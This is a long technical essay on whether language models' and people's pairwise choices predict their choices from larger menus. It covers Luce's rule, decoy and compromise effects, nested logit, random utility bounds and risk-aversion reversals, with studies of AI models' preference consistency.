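In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested whether models' pairwise choices fit a single ranking plus random noise. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from four lists of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which potential victim in a driving dilemma to sacrifice, which city was larger and which isotope had the longer half-life. If a model has one ranking plus random noise, and picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80%, it should pick A over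 C at least 80% of the time. The models broke this rule more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and order held fixed.

The researchers then fitted a model in which each answer comes from one of several rankings, drawn at random. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, a single ranking was enough. In the others, the effective number of rankings went as high as 4.9. Gemma 4 (31B), which Buchanan and Foster also tested, needed one ranking for three of the tasks but about three rankings for jokes.

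None of these tasks involved risk. Portfolios may be easier to rank consistently because the question states the relevant figures, whereas a model has to recall a city's population or judge a joke for itself. Still, some models needed several rankings even for city populations, which have a correct order.

### Agents that calculate

The best reason to expect property alpha from current models is that many of them seem to calculate expected values, as the price-list results suggested. If an agent calculates each option's expected value from that option's description alone and picks the option with the highest value, the other options don't affect its calculations, so its choices must follow one ranking on menus of any size. The same is true of an agent that calculates expected utilities with a fixed utility function, so the argument does not depend on risk neutrality.

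Some models' choices between a gamble and a sure amount fit this account much better than others'. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble in 99.2% of trials when its expected value was higher than the sure amount and in 2.6% when it was lower. For GPT-4o mini, an older model, the figures were 82.9% and 53.6%. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2026) found a similar divide among 20 models. Reasoning models came close to maximising the expected payoff, and their choices changed little with the order of the options or with whether they were described as gains or losses. Conversational models were less consistent and more sensitive to both. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was a key factor.

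However, a model that calculates expected values for a pair might not do so for ten options. It could discard most of the list without calculating and compare only the rest, and its choice would then depend on how it made the shortlist. Expected value also doesn't settle ties. When the gamble and the sure amount had equal expected values, models in the first study of *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* took the gamble from 14% to 57% of the time, so something other than expected value must have affected their choices. And a choice among software tools or project plans rarely comes with stated probabilities, so the agent has to estimate them. If its estimate for one plan depends on which other plans are listed, its pairwise choices are no longer guaranteed to predict its choice from the full list.

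### Consistent pairs, different menus

Property alpha implies transitivity, but not the reverse. Osborne and Rubinstein's example of a median rule, applied here to risk, shows why. An agent following the rule orders its options from safest to riskiest and picks the middle one, or the safer of the two middle ones if the number is even. Offered a savings account, a bond fund and a share fund two at a time, the agent always picks the safer option. These pairwise choices are transitive, with the savings account on top, but the agent picks the bond fund when offered all three.

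Such agents are not rare among the logical possibilities. Three options allow 24 possible choice functions. Eighteen of them have transitive pairwise choices, but the agent also picks the top-ranked option from the full menu in only six of those. A perfect transitivity score like GPT-4o's would therefore be compatible with any choice from the full menu of three.

Luce's rule can fail in the same way. Suppose an agent ranks the three investments from safest to riskiest in half its runs and from riskiest to safest in the other half. Each option then wins 50% of the time in every pair. These results pass the product test, and Luce's rule predicts that the agent will pick each investment from the full menu a third of the time. But the agent follows one of its two rankings in every run, so it picks the savings account half the time, the share fund half the time and the bond fund never. The rankings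 that Chawla and colleagues inferred are less extreme, but they create the same problem, because pairwise odds alone do not show how often an agent follows each ranking.

One larger menu can be enough to show that no set of values fits an agent's choices. In an example from Alós-Ferrer and Mihm, an agent picks A over D more often than it picks B over D, but picks B more often than A from a menu of A, B and C.

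### Replies in defence of pairs

Pairwise tests may be enough for a developer who needs only the top choice, not exact odds. Buchanan and Foster found that adding an option often changed the strength of a model's preference between the original two, but their order stayed fairly stable unless they were almost equally good. In the example above, Qwen's log-odds for the 12% portfolio over the 8% one are about 1. A shift of 0.5 against the 12% portfolio would cut the odds from 2.7:1 to about 1.7:1, so Qwen would still favor it. This argument is weaker for long menus, where the best two options are more likely to be close.

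Another reply is that violations of property alpha are costly, so developers have a reason to remove them. Osborne and Rubinstein show that any violation makes an agent vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose the middle-picking agent holds the bond fund. A trader offers to replace it with the savings account for a small fee, and the agent accepts because it is choosing between only two options. The trader then offers to replace the savings account with either of the other two. The agent now faces all three options, so it pays again to get the bond fund back. As Osborne and Rubinstein note, the trick works only on an agent that fails to notice it. And developers' having a reason to remove violations is not evidence that they have done so.

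Buchanan and Foster tried to train models to satisfy independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), scoring them from 0 to 1, where 1 means no violation. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 0.92 before this training. Training it to be almost risk-neutral lowered its score to 0.36, but it scored 0.95 when the training also penalised violations. For a more cautious target, the penalty raised the score from 0.59 to 0.80, which was still below the original 0.92. The penalties therefore mostly reversed declines that the simpler training had caused.

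A developer can also make the agent choose by comparing pairs. In *Implementing Rational Choice Functions with LLMs*, Karnysheva, Drescher and Klakow (2025) designed several such procedures and tried them on an assistant for cars. In one, a program prompts the model with every pair in both orders and treats contradictory answers as a tie. Each option gets a point for every option it beats and half a point for every tie, and the program picks the option with the most points. The program counts the points once, over all the options, so removing some of them from a menu cannot change the order of the rest.

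Ten options take 90 questions, and the program sometimes has to override the model's preferences. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all three get the same number of points, so the program treats A and B as equally good even though the model prefers A. The guarantee also applies only to the whole procedure. If a developer tests a model on pairs and then gives it the full list, it may not choose the option that won the most comparisons.

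## The case that choices depend on the menu

Critics of relying on pairwise tests alone question the assumption that an agent has a ranking before it sees the menu. They argue that people often form their preferences while comparing the options on offer, and that AI agents may do the same. A pairwise test could then describe an agent's choices from pairs correctly but predict its choice from ten options poorly, because no single ranking explains both. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on people, who violate the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA) in predictable ways.

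### The attraction effect

Suppose a shop sells two beers. One costs $1.80 for a six-pack and is rated 50 out of 100 for quality, and the other costs $2.60 and is rated 70. The shop then adds a third beer that costs $1.80 and is rated 40. Nobody has a reason to buy it, because the first beer is better and costs the same. But it is not clearly worse than the $2.60 beer, because it is cheaper. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) used this example to introduce what researchers now call the attraction effect, in which a dominated option, or decoy, draws people towards the option that dominates it.

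In one experiment, 153 business students chose among beers, cars, restaurants, lotteries, brands of film and television sets. They chose one car 44% of the time without a decoy and 66% of the time with one. On average, a decoy raised the share of the option that dominated it by 9.2 percentage points, although students hardly ever chose the decoy. For lotteries, the average gain was only 2 points.

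The result contradicted more theories of choice than an ordinary violation of IIA would have. Psychologists already knew that a new option tends to take more choices from options similar to it, which violates Luce's rule. But nearly all theories kept a weaker condition called regularity, under which adding an option never makes people more likely to choose an existing one. Even an agent that draws one of several rankings at random in each run satisfies regularity, because adding an option never moves an existing one to the top of a ranking. So no such mixture of rankings can reproduce the choices of an agent that shows the attraction effect.

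Researchers dispute how far the effect extends. *The Limits of Attraction* (Frederick, Lee and Baskin, 2014) reports no sign of it in 19 studies where people could see, taste or recognise at least one feature of the options instead of reading a number for it. The options included fruit, soft drinks and hotel rooms shown in photographs. But the effect appeared clearly with lotteries described in numbers. When people chose between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516, which both have an expected value of about $144, 14% took the riskier lottery. In another group, who could also choose a 23% chance of $507, 28% took the riskier lottery, although the added option was worse than it in both probability and prize. With smaller prizes, a similar decoy raised the share from 21% to 37%. When a shaded wheel showed the probabilities instead, the decoys made almost no difference.

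A forecast based on pairwise choices would have been badly wrong for the numerical lotteries. In the first experiment, the odds against choosing the riskier lottery were about 6 to 1 without the decoy and at most 2.6 to 1 with it. An AI agent that reads a list of investments usually also gets numbers, so its situation is closer to the experiments that found the effect than to those that did not.

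Hasan, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test, reported in *A registered report on presentation factors that influence the attraction effect*. A journal had accepted the design before they collected the data. In choices among consumer goods by 2,293 people, they found a robust attraction effect whose strength depended on the order of the options and on whether people saw numbers or graphs. They also list earlier experiments in which the effect vanished or reversed. Lang (2026), in *Context effects in consumer decision-making*, reviewed 460 tests of 15 menu effects and concluded that the attraction effect and the compromise effect, described below, have the most solid support. Too few of the tests involved real purchases, but Lang cites evidence that the attraction effect is stronger when people have to pay for what they choose. Crosetto and Gaudeul (2016) found that people in their experiment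 still preferred the option that dominated the decoy until it cost 8% more than its competitor.

### The compromise effect

A new option can change people's choices without being worse than anything on the menu. In an experiment in *Choice Based on Reasons* (Simonson, 1989), students chose among television sets described by price and picture quality. Both menus below included the sets priced at $299 and $350.

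| Third set on the menu | Middle option | Share choosing the $299 set | Share choosing the $350 set |
|---|---|---|---|
| $146, lowest quality | $299 | 48% | 43% |
| $503, highest quality | $350 | 23% | 51% |

On each menu, the middle set was the more popular of the two. This is the compromise effect, in which an option becomes more popular when it becomes the middle one.

Simonson also tested the effect with batteries, showing students a third battery they could not choose. The two available batteries lasted 12 and 14 hours, and the longer-lasting one was more likely to corrode. When the unavailable battery lasted 10 hours, 66% chose the 12-hour battery. When it lasted 16 hours, only 40% did. Both groups chose from the same two options, so neither differences between the students' fixed rankings nor choices lost to the third battery can explain the change.

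*A meta-analysis of extremeness aversion* (2016) combined 142 experimental results and found that people reliably favoured middle options, a pattern known as the compromise effect, but that the strength of the effect varied greatly with the research method. According to Lang, most experiments that compared real with hypothetical purchases found a weaker compromise effect when people paid. *Seemingly More Extreme* reports nine experiments with 9,671 people, who chose objectively more extreme options from larger menus. A long list often has several options near each end, which makes any one of them seem less extreme. A preference for the middle measured on three options may therefore predict choices from ten poorly.

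### Good reasons to take the menu into account

People can have good reason to change their preference when the menu changes. In an example from Amartya Sen, a distant acquaintance invites someone to tea, and they would rather accept than go home. If the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, they may prefer to go home, because the extra option is evidence about the host, and so about what tea with this host would be like.

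People may also follow norms that refer to the menu itself. In another of Sen's examples, a guest wants as much cake as possible but thinks it rude to take the largest slice. The guest takes the medium slice when offered a small, a medium and a large one, but takes the smaller slice when offered any two of them. A researcher who tested only pairs would conclude that the guest prefers less cake. Huber and colleagues mention a similar case, in which a diner who never orders the most expensive dish on the menu becomes more willing to order a dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one.

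The same kind of rule could make an AI agent's pairwise results seriously misleading. Suppose riskier investments always offer higher expected returns, and a user tells an agent to maximise expected return but never to pick the riskiest investment on the list. The agent picks the safer investment from any pair, so it appears as cautious as possible in a pairwise test, but it picks the second riskiest from a list of ten.

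Sen also noted that the meaning of an option can depend on what the chooser turns down. Going without food, for example, counts as fasting only when food is available. This seems less relevant to an agent choosing investments, since a bond's return does not depend on which other investments the agent rejected.

The argument from information applies most directly to AI agents, because the menu is part of the prompt. If a user's shortlist consists of nine speculative shares and a savings account, the user is probably willing to take some risk, and a good adviser would allow for that. Splitting the shortlist into pairs removes most of this evidence. The argument from norms applies too, because users and developers write norms into instructions, and a model may have learned some from human text.

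Simonson proposed that people who are unsure what they want pick the option they can most easily justify, and that a decoy gives them a reason to pick the option that beats it. In support of this, the attraction effect was on average 17 percentage points larger among students who expected to defend their choices in class, though the compromise effect hardly changed. Developers train many language models on people's ratings of their answers, and this training could similarly favour choices that are easy to defend.

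The way an agent compares options could also produce an attraction effect without any such motive. Suppose an agent compares every pair on a menu and picks the option with the most wins. If two options are evenly matched and a decoy is worse than only the first, the first always beats the decoy, while the second may sometimes lose to it. Huber and colleagues suggested this as one explanation for the students' choices.

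None of this shows that AI agents have menu effects. To find out, researchers would need to run decoy tests on the models themselves. An agent that calculates expected values would ignore a decoy.

### Risk attitudes that change with the test

People's measured attitude to risk also depends on the test. In one experiment, 1,507 people took six tests with real money at stake. In one test, they inflated a virtual balloon that earned more as it grew but paid nothing if it burst, and no one came out as risk-seeking. In another, they turned over cards that mostly brought gains but sometimes a loss, and 79% came out as risk-seeking. In two tests based on price lists, the figures were 16% and 24%.

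The tests mostly did not rank people in the same order from most to least cautious. If they had, they could still have been useful. The correlation between people's ranks on any two tests ranged from 0.06 to 0.34, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. The two price-list tests had the highest correlation, but a person's rank on one still accounted for only about 12% of the variation in rank on the other. The correlation between the main price lists and the balloon test was 0.11.

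A richer formula did not solve the problem. The researchers fitted prospect theory, which allows people to distort probabilities and to weight losses differently from gains. The typical person's estimated weight on losses was 1.64 times the weight on gains in the price lists, but only 0.43 times in the card test. Correcting for measurement error did not change the overall results much.

The researchers concluded that people may construct a risk preference in response to each test. All six tests consisted of repeated choices between two options, so this finding is not direct evidence of menu effects. But if a person's risk parameter does not carry over from one two-option test to another, there is less reason to expect it to carry over to a menu of ten options.

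### Language models' valuations

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, looked for a similar problem in language models. They gave six models a short description of a person's priorities, such as keeping air fares low, and asked questions about flights, apartments and hotels. In some questions, they asked for the most the person would pay for a single item. In others, they gave two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the two offers equally attractive.

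If a model's answers come from one utility function, its valuations of single options must agree with its direct comparisons between them. Suppose one flight costs $220 and another $360, and the model answers that the person would pay at most $300 for the first and $400 for the second. The first is then worth $80 more than its price and the second $40 more, so in a direct comparison the model should answer that the second would have to be $40 cheaper to be as good as the first. If it answers that the second could cost $10 more, the two methods recommend different flights.

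Each model answered each of 300 questions 15 times. For each model, Ford and colleagues then assigned every item the dollar value that best fitted the model's average answers, without assuming anything about how features such as travel time affect that value. The percentages below show the typical remaining error relative to the prices of the offers. The last column shows in how many of the 48 comparisons the two methods clearly favoured opposite offers.

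| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Opposite choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 1 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 5 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 1 |

No model's answers fitted a single utility function. The researchers tested each model on nine combinations of subject and personal description. Five models failed on all nine, and Qwen failed on four. The two methods differed by more than sampling error could explain in 42% to 88% of comparisons, depending on the model.

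The models' answers to the comparison questions were also sometimes inconsistent with each other. If A is worth $30 more than B, and B $20 more than C, then A should be worth $50 more than C. When the models compared pairs like A and C directly, their answers differed detectably from such sums in 6% to 69% of cases, though the difference rarely changed which offer they preferred. In a smaller test, splitting one large change into many small steps increased the errors. For GPT-OSS 120B, the average error rose from 8% of the price with two steps to 36% with sixteen.

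The large errors for hotels should be interpreted cautiously. The researchers assumed that an offer's utility is the item's value minus its price, which means each dollar matters equally at any price. That is doubtful for hotel rooms priced from $100 to $1,000 a night, because a person on a limited budget may care more about each dollar as the price rises. A good fit was also harder to get for hotels, where only three values had to account for 23 average answers, than for flights, where 19 values had to account for 38.

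The models were judging what someone else would want, and no question offered more than two items. The study shows that a model's valuations depend on the form of the question, which is a broader problem than menu effects. The problem was limited for a developer who only needs to know the better of two offers, because the two methods clearly disagreed in at most 6 of 48 comparisons.

### Making the menu part of the preference

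A defender of utility functions can answer that these preferences look inconsistent only because researchers describe the options too narrowly. Taking the medium slice is polite when a larger one remains but not when it is the largest. If we treat these as two different options, the guest's choices are consistent. In general, we can replace the utility u(x) of an option x with u(x, M), its utility when the menu is M.

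A utility function that depends on the menu, u(x, M), can account for any choice function, because we can give a utility of 1 to whatever the agent picks from each menu and 0 to everything else. The trouble is that the agent's choices from pairs then place no restriction on its choice from a larger menu, because the utilities for that menu are separate numbers.

To predict anything, a theory has to specify in advance which features of the menu matter. Suppose an agent gives a savings account a score of 1.0, a bond fund 0.8 and a share fund 0.5, and adds 0.3 to whichever option is in the middle. It picks the savings account over either fund in a pair, but it picks the bond fund from the full menu because that fund's score rises to 1.1. This theory could turn out to be false, but tests on ordinary pairs cannot detect the added 0.3 because a pair has no middle option.

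## The case for predicting menus with richer models

A developer can reject Luce's rule and still use pairwise tests. The rule assumes that a new option takes choices from all the others in proportion to their shares. Richer models drop that assumption, and their supporters argue that the pairwise data are sound and only the formula for extending them to menus needs replacing. However, several richer models can fit the same pairwise answers equally well and still predict different choices from a menu of ten options.

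### Red buses and blue buses

The best-known case against Luce's rule comes from transport. Bierlaire's *Nested logit* describes commuters who can travel by car or by bus, with equal travel times. A model that considers only travel time predicts that half of them will drive. If the city then paints some of its buses red and the rest blue, Luce's rule treats the car, the red buses and the blue buses as three equally good options, so the predicted share of drivers falls to a third even though only the paint has changed. A sensible forecast would keep half the commuters in their cars and split the rest between the two colours.

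Pairwise tests would not have revealed the problem. Commuters would split evenly in each pair (car and red bus, car and blue bus, red bus and blue bus), as Luce's rule predicts for three equally good options.

Each option's utility is V + ε, where V is the part the researcher can calculate (here, from travel time) and ε is everything else. Luce's rule follows if each ε is an independent draw from the same extreme-value distribution, a lopsided bell curve. *Discrete Choice Methods with Simulation* (Train, 2009) credits Daniel McFadden with proving in 1974 that the rule's formula also implies this distribution. But ε includes fares, comfort and convenience, which are the same for red and blue buses. A commuter who hates waiting at bus stops will dislike both, so their ε values are not independent.

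The nested logit model allows for this by sorting similar options into groups, or nests, whose members share part of their ε. With the two kinds of bus in one nest, the share of drivers is

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^λ),

where λ (lambda) lies between 0 and 1 and is smaller the more the buses have in common. At λ = 1 they have nothing unobserved in common, and the formula gives Luce's one third. As λ approaches 0, the share of drivers approaches a half. More generally, n equally good options in one nest take as many choices from the rest of the menu as n^λ separate options would.

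This greatly changes the earlier forecast for Qwen 3 (8B). Under Luce's rule, the 12% portfolio's share fell from 65% to 24% when the menu gained seven more portfolios as good as the 8% one. If the eight similar portfolios are funds that track the same market, and λ is 0.5, they count as 2.8 options instead of eight, and the 12% portfolio keeps a share of 45%. With λ close to 0, its share would stay close to 65%.

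Bierlaire estimates λ from 2,544 choices among three flights: one non-stop, one with a stop on the same airline, and one with a stop and a change of airline. When the two one-stop flights are nested together, the estimate is 0.55, which means a correlation of about 0.7 between the unexplained parts of their utilities. The nested model fits significantly better than Luce's rule. But these travellers chose from menus of three, and choices between two options reveal less about λ.

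Pairwise choices do contain some evidence of nesting. When an agent compares two options from the same nest, the shared part of ε cancels, so the agent picks the better one more consistently. Suppose the log-odds are 1 for fund A over a bond and 0.5 for fund B over the bond. Luce's rule predicts log-odds of 0.5 for A over B, but if the two funds share a nest and λ is 0.5, the log-odds are 1. The product test described earlier would detect the difference. When A and B are equally good, however, as with the red and blue buses, the log-odds between them are zero whatever λ is, so comparing them provides no evidence of nesting.

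The developer also has to decide which options belong together. This is easy for index funds and harder for project plans. A more flexible approach is to let every pair of options have its own correlation, by extending Thurstone's model:

P(A over B) = Φ[(m_A − m_B) / √(v_A + v_B − 2c_AB)],

where c_AB is the covariance, which is larger when the values of A and B tend to rise and fall together. But ten options then require 53 separate numbers to predict every menu, and the pairs supply only 45 choice probabilities. A formula that ties an option's average value to its features could make up the difference, if the formula is right.

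### What pairs leave undetermined

Luce's rule, nested logit and Thurstone's model are all random utility models. *Alternative Computational Formulations for Testing Discrete-Choice Random Utility Models* (Chang, Saito and Zhu, 2026) defines this class using rankings. The agent draws a ranking of all the options from a fixed distribution and picks the highest-ranked option on the menu. Any distribution is allowed, so the class also includes agents that switch between two or three fixed rankings.

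One agent might draw all six rankings of A, B and C equally often, while another might draw only ABC or CBA, each half the time.

| Rankings drawn | Every pair | A from all three | B from all three | C from all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 50–50 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| ABC or CBA | 50–50 | 50% | 0% | 50% |

The second agent is the one whose choices among three investments Luce's rule failed to predict. A few dozen trials with the full menu would distinguish it from the first agent, which no number of pairwise questions can do.

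### How far pairs limit the choice from a menu

Even without knowing the distribution of rankings, a developer can work out the highest and lowest share that an option could have on the full menu. Suppose an agent picks A over each of n rivals with probability p. It picks A from the full menu only when A ranks above all of them. This cannot happen more often than A ranks above the first rival, so A's share is at most p. For the lower limit, note that each rival ranks above A in a share 1 − p of runs. If no two rivals ever do so in the same run, A loses in n(1 − p) of all runs. Any overlap reduces that figure. So

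1 − n(1 − p) ≤ P(A from the full menu) ≤ p,

with 0 as the lower limit whenever the left side is negative. The table applies this to a menu of ten, where A has nine rivals.

| A's share in each pair | Lowest possible share of the menu | Luce's rule | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.80 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |

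Both extremes in the 0.90 row are possible. An agent that ranks A last in a tenth of its runs and first in the others picks A 90% of the time. Another agent might rank A first in a tenth of its runs and second in the rest, with each of the nine rivals first equally often. That agent picks each of the ten options 10% of the time, although A beats every rival in 90% of pairwise comparisons.

The limits are more useful when the model chooses more consistently. According to its fitted formula, Qwen 3 (8B) picks the 12% portfolio over an 8% one in 73% of runs. On the menu of ten with eight 8% portfolios, the 12% portfolio could have any share from 0 to 73%. For Gemma 4, which has a much larger κ, the same calculation gives 90% to 99%. So if a model nearly always picks the same option in each pair, its pairwise choices predict its choice from the menu well under any random utility model.

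Testing A's rivals against each other can narrow the range for A's share. Suppose A beats both B and C 60% of the time. The formula puts A's share of choices from the menu of three between 20% and 60%. If B also beats C 95% of the time, the agent can pick C from the menu in at most 5% of runs and B in at most 40%, so it must pick A in at least 55%.

Tests on menus of three can reveal differences between agents that pairwise tests miss. In the 0.90 row, the agent that sometimes ranks A last picks A 90% of the time from a menu of A and any two rivals, while the agent that rotates its favourites picks A 80% of the time. Luce's rule predicts 81.8%. If a developer tested all 36 such menus and found exactly 81.8% each time, A's share of the full menu would have to lie between about 25% and 62%, which is still a wide range but much narrower than 10% to 90%. The measurements would have to be precise,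 because a result of 80% would imply a share of only 10% on the full menu.

### Regularity and the Block–Marschak inequalities

These models are limited by regularity, which means that adding an option never raises another option's share. No choice of nests or correlations can therefore reproduce the attraction effect, which violates regularity.

With three options, regularity also implies the lower limit, because A gets whatever B and C leave, and neither can have a larger share of the menu than it had against A alone. Longer menus bring further conditions, which Henry Block and Jacob Marschak derived in 1960. For any menu M and any option x on it,

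Σ (−1)^k P(x from N) ≥ 0,

where N runs over M itself and every larger menu that contains M, and k is the number of options that N has in addition to those in M. The sum equals the probability of drawing a ranking in which x is the best option in M but every option outside M ranks above x. Since a probability cannot be negative, neither can the sum.

With four options A, B, C and D, one of these inequalities is

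P(A from AB) − P(A from ABC) − P(A from ABD) + P(A from ABCD) ≥ 0.

Under a random utility model, adding C to a menu cannot lower A's share of choices by more when D is already there than when it is not. If adding C to a menu of A and B lowers A's share from 60% to 50%, adding C to a menu of A, B and D can lower A's share by at most 10 percentage points. Jean-Claude Falmagne proved in 1978 that a random utility model fits an agent's choices whenever they satisfy all the inequalities of this kind, provided the researcher has observed every menu.

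Researchers rarely observe every menu, so Chang and colleagues treat the choice probabilities on the missing menus as unknowns and check whether any values for them would satisfy all the inequalities. The calculation is manageable because ten options have only 5,120 inequalities, compared with more than 3.6 million rankings. A developer could adapt the method to find the highest and lowest share of choices an option could receive on the full menu, given the pairwise results. Chang and colleagues used it to test the random utility assumption, which failed for both AI models they tested, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-6 Luna. When the assumption fails, a model's actual choices may fall outside those limits.

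### Several rankings in one language model

Chawla and colleagues, who found that one ranking plus noise could not explain the pairwise choices of seven language models, tried to recover the separate rankings. They had put every pair to the models in four wordings and both orders, with random letters as labels, and they fitted the formula

P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ[αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(s_jk − s_ik))].

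For each answer, the model uses ordering k with probability πₖ. With probability αₖ, the answer is then a coin toss; otherwise, it follows the Bradley–Terry model with that ordering's scores, s. The coin toss allows for cases where a language model has no basis for choosing. The researchers allowed up to five orderings and used a prior that favours fewer.

To test whether the extra orderings were just fitting noise, they left out a fifth of the pairs at a time and predicted the answers from the rest. In most combinations of model and task, the mixture predicted at least as well as a single Bradley–Terry ordering, with or without coin tosses. The gains were largest for the driving dilemmas and the isotopes. However, finding several orderings does not guarantee better predictions. Five of the seven models appeared to have more than one ordering for jokes, and four did for city populations,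 but the gains on those tasks were small or absent.

DeepSeek-R1 (14B) illustrates how much the orderings could matter on a menu. It ranked Denver third among the 50 cities by population in two orderings with a combined weight of 41%, and 41st in its main ordering. To simplify, suppose a model ranks Denver above nine evenly matched cities in 41% of runs and below all of them in the rest. It then picks Denver over each of the nine 41% of the time. From these pairwise rates, Luce's rule predicts that the model will pick Denver from the menu of ten in 7% of runs, while the mixture of orderings predicts 41%.

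Chawla and colleagues did not test the mixture on menus of more than two options, and it still cannot distinguish the two agents with identical pairwise choices. If an agent draws only ABC or CBA, a prior that favours few orderings would lead the mixture to fit one ordering with equal scores. The researchers also acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish several orderings from noise correlated across items. In tests on artificial data, it worked well with up to four orderings but less well with five, so the highest estimates, near 4.9, are the least reliable.

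The orderings are also hard to identify from choices. An agent that alternates between ABCD and BADC chooses each option from every menu as often as one that alternates between ABDC and BACD. This doesn't make forecasts worse, but it is a reason not to treat each fitted ordering as a distinct set of values inside the model.

In that paper, "random utility model" means only a model with a single set of scores and independent noise. The evidence against such models does not count against the broader class, which includes the mixture.

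### Noise that differs between menus

A forecast also depends on how a difference in utility translates into odds. Buchanan and Foster assume that the scale κ is the same for every pair of portfolios. A more flexible formula allows the noise to vary:

P(X over Y) = F[(U(X) − U(Y)) / σ(X, Y)],

where U is expected utility, F is an increasing function such as the logistic curve, and σ is the amount of noise for that particular pair. An agent might choose more carefully when the stakes are high, for instance, or less consistently when the outcomes vary widely. The noise could also depend on the length of the list.

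Sung and Wincelberg (2026) point out in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that if σ can take any value for any pair, the formula implies only that the agent picks its preferred option more than half the time. To forecast anything more, a researcher has to restrict how σ varies. Sung and Wincelberg require similar pairs to have similar amounts of noise, and they show that even this mild restriction creates a serious problem for the two most common utility functions.

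Those functions are the exponential function, such as −exp(−0.01x), and the power function, such as x^0.71. Sung and Wincelberg illustrate the problem with two imaginary people, Anne and Bob, who both have power functions. Anne is more cautious, with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 0.8 compared with Bob's 0.3, and her choices are less noisy. The table gives the predicted share of trials in which each takes a sure amount over an even gamble with the same expected value, first at the original stakes and then with every amount tripled.

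| Sure amount | Even gamble | Anne | Bob | Anne, tripled stakes | Bob, tripled stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | $4 or $12 | 60% | 57% | 62% | 65% |
| $10 | $4 or $16 | 65% | 62% | 69% | 74% |
| $14 | $6 or $22 | 64% | 63% | 68% | 77% |

Anne chooses the sure amount more often than Bob at the original stakes, as expected, but Bob chooses it more often when the stakes triple. This happens because tripling every amount multiplies the utility difference between the two options by 3^0.2, or 1.25, for Anne and by 3^0.7, or 2.16, for Bob. Both still prefer the sure amount, but Bob's preference is now larger relative to the noise in his choices.

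Sung and Wincelberg call this a reversal, meaning that the more risk-averse person picks the riskier option more often. With power utility functions and noise that stays fixed for each person, it happens for every such pair of options once the stakes are high enough. With exponential functions, it happens once a large enough sum is added to every outcome. For example, adding $100 shrinks utility differences to 37% for an agent with a risk parameter of 0.01 but to 14% for one with a parameter of 0.02, so the more risk-averse agent moves faster towards choosing at random.

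A developer who compares two AI agents by their fitted risk parameters could therefore misjudge which will choose the safe option more often. Someone who fitted the same model to only the choices at tripled stakes would classify Bob as the bolder of the two, even though he took the sure amount more often. Sung and Wincelberg doubt that people behave as these models predict. They cite an experiment by David Bruner in which more risk-averse people were less likely to pick the riskier of two options with the same expected value.

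### Utility functions that avoid reversals

Making the noise more flexible does not solve the problem. Sung and Wincelberg prove that some pairs still produce reversals for any two exponential functions, or any two power functions, with different risk parameters. This holds even if each person has a different kind of noise that varies from pair to pair, as long as similar pairs have similar noise. Replacing expected utilities with certainty equivalents does not help either.

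Their general test uses the second derivative of the utility function, which measures how sharply it curves. Let u_A belong to the more cautious agent and u_B to the other. Reversals are unavoidable exactly when the ratio

u_B″(x) / u_A″(x)

has no upper limit. For two exponential functions with parameters a > b, the ratio is (b/a)exp[(a − b)x], which grows without limit as x increases. For two power functions, it is (b/a)x^(a − b), which does the same.

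Some simple families pass the test. One contains functions such as ln(α + x), where a smaller α means a more cautious agent. Another gives each agent a weighted average of two fixed exponential functions, one more cautious than the other, so the researcher estimates only the weight on the more cautious function. Two power functions can be used instead. In the exponential version, lowering the weight changes preferences in the same way as giving the agent more starting money, so the estimate has a natural interpretation.

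Buchanan and Foster's function, x − βx², also passes the test over the range where it increases. Its second derivative is −2β everywhere, so the ratio for any two models is constant. But passing means only that the utility functions do not force a reversal. Differences in noise can still produce one, as in this example from the 2026 estimates. Suppose two portfolios both return 10% on average, with standard deviations of 10% and 20%. Ministral has the highest β of the twelve models, 0.011, but a κ of only 0.098, so the formula predicts that it picks the safer portfolio 58% of the time. Gemma 4, with a β of 0.004 and a κ of 1.482, should pick it about 86% of the time. Ministral has the more cautious utility function, but its answers are so much noisier that it is predicted to choose the riskier portfolio more often.

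### Reversals on longer menus

A menu of three or more options may not include one that is a safer version of another, so Sung and Wincelberg compare the total risk each agent takes on. An agent that picks X half the time and Y half the time in effect faces a lottery over the outcomes of both. They call it a compound reversal when the more cautious agent's combined lottery has the same expected value as the other agent's but is riskier.

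Their example uses three lotteries, each with an expected value of 50.

| Lottery | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| X | 0 (chance 1/6), 50 (4/6), 100 (1/6) |
| Y | 0 (1/3), 75 (2/3) |
| Z | 25 (2/3), 100 (1/3) |

None of the three lotteries is a riskier version of another, but an even mixture of Y and Z is a riskier version of X. Suppose two agents have exponential utility functions with risk parameters of 0.357 and 0.024, and both follow Luce's rule with the same scale. The more cautious agent picks X in 31% of runs, Y in 19% and Z in 49%. The bolder agent picks them in 61%, 5% and 35%. The cautious agent therefore picks X about 30 percentage points less often and makes up the difference equally from Y and Z, so it takes on more risk overall. Pairwise tests on these lotteries could not have shown such a reversal, because no two of them differ only in risk.

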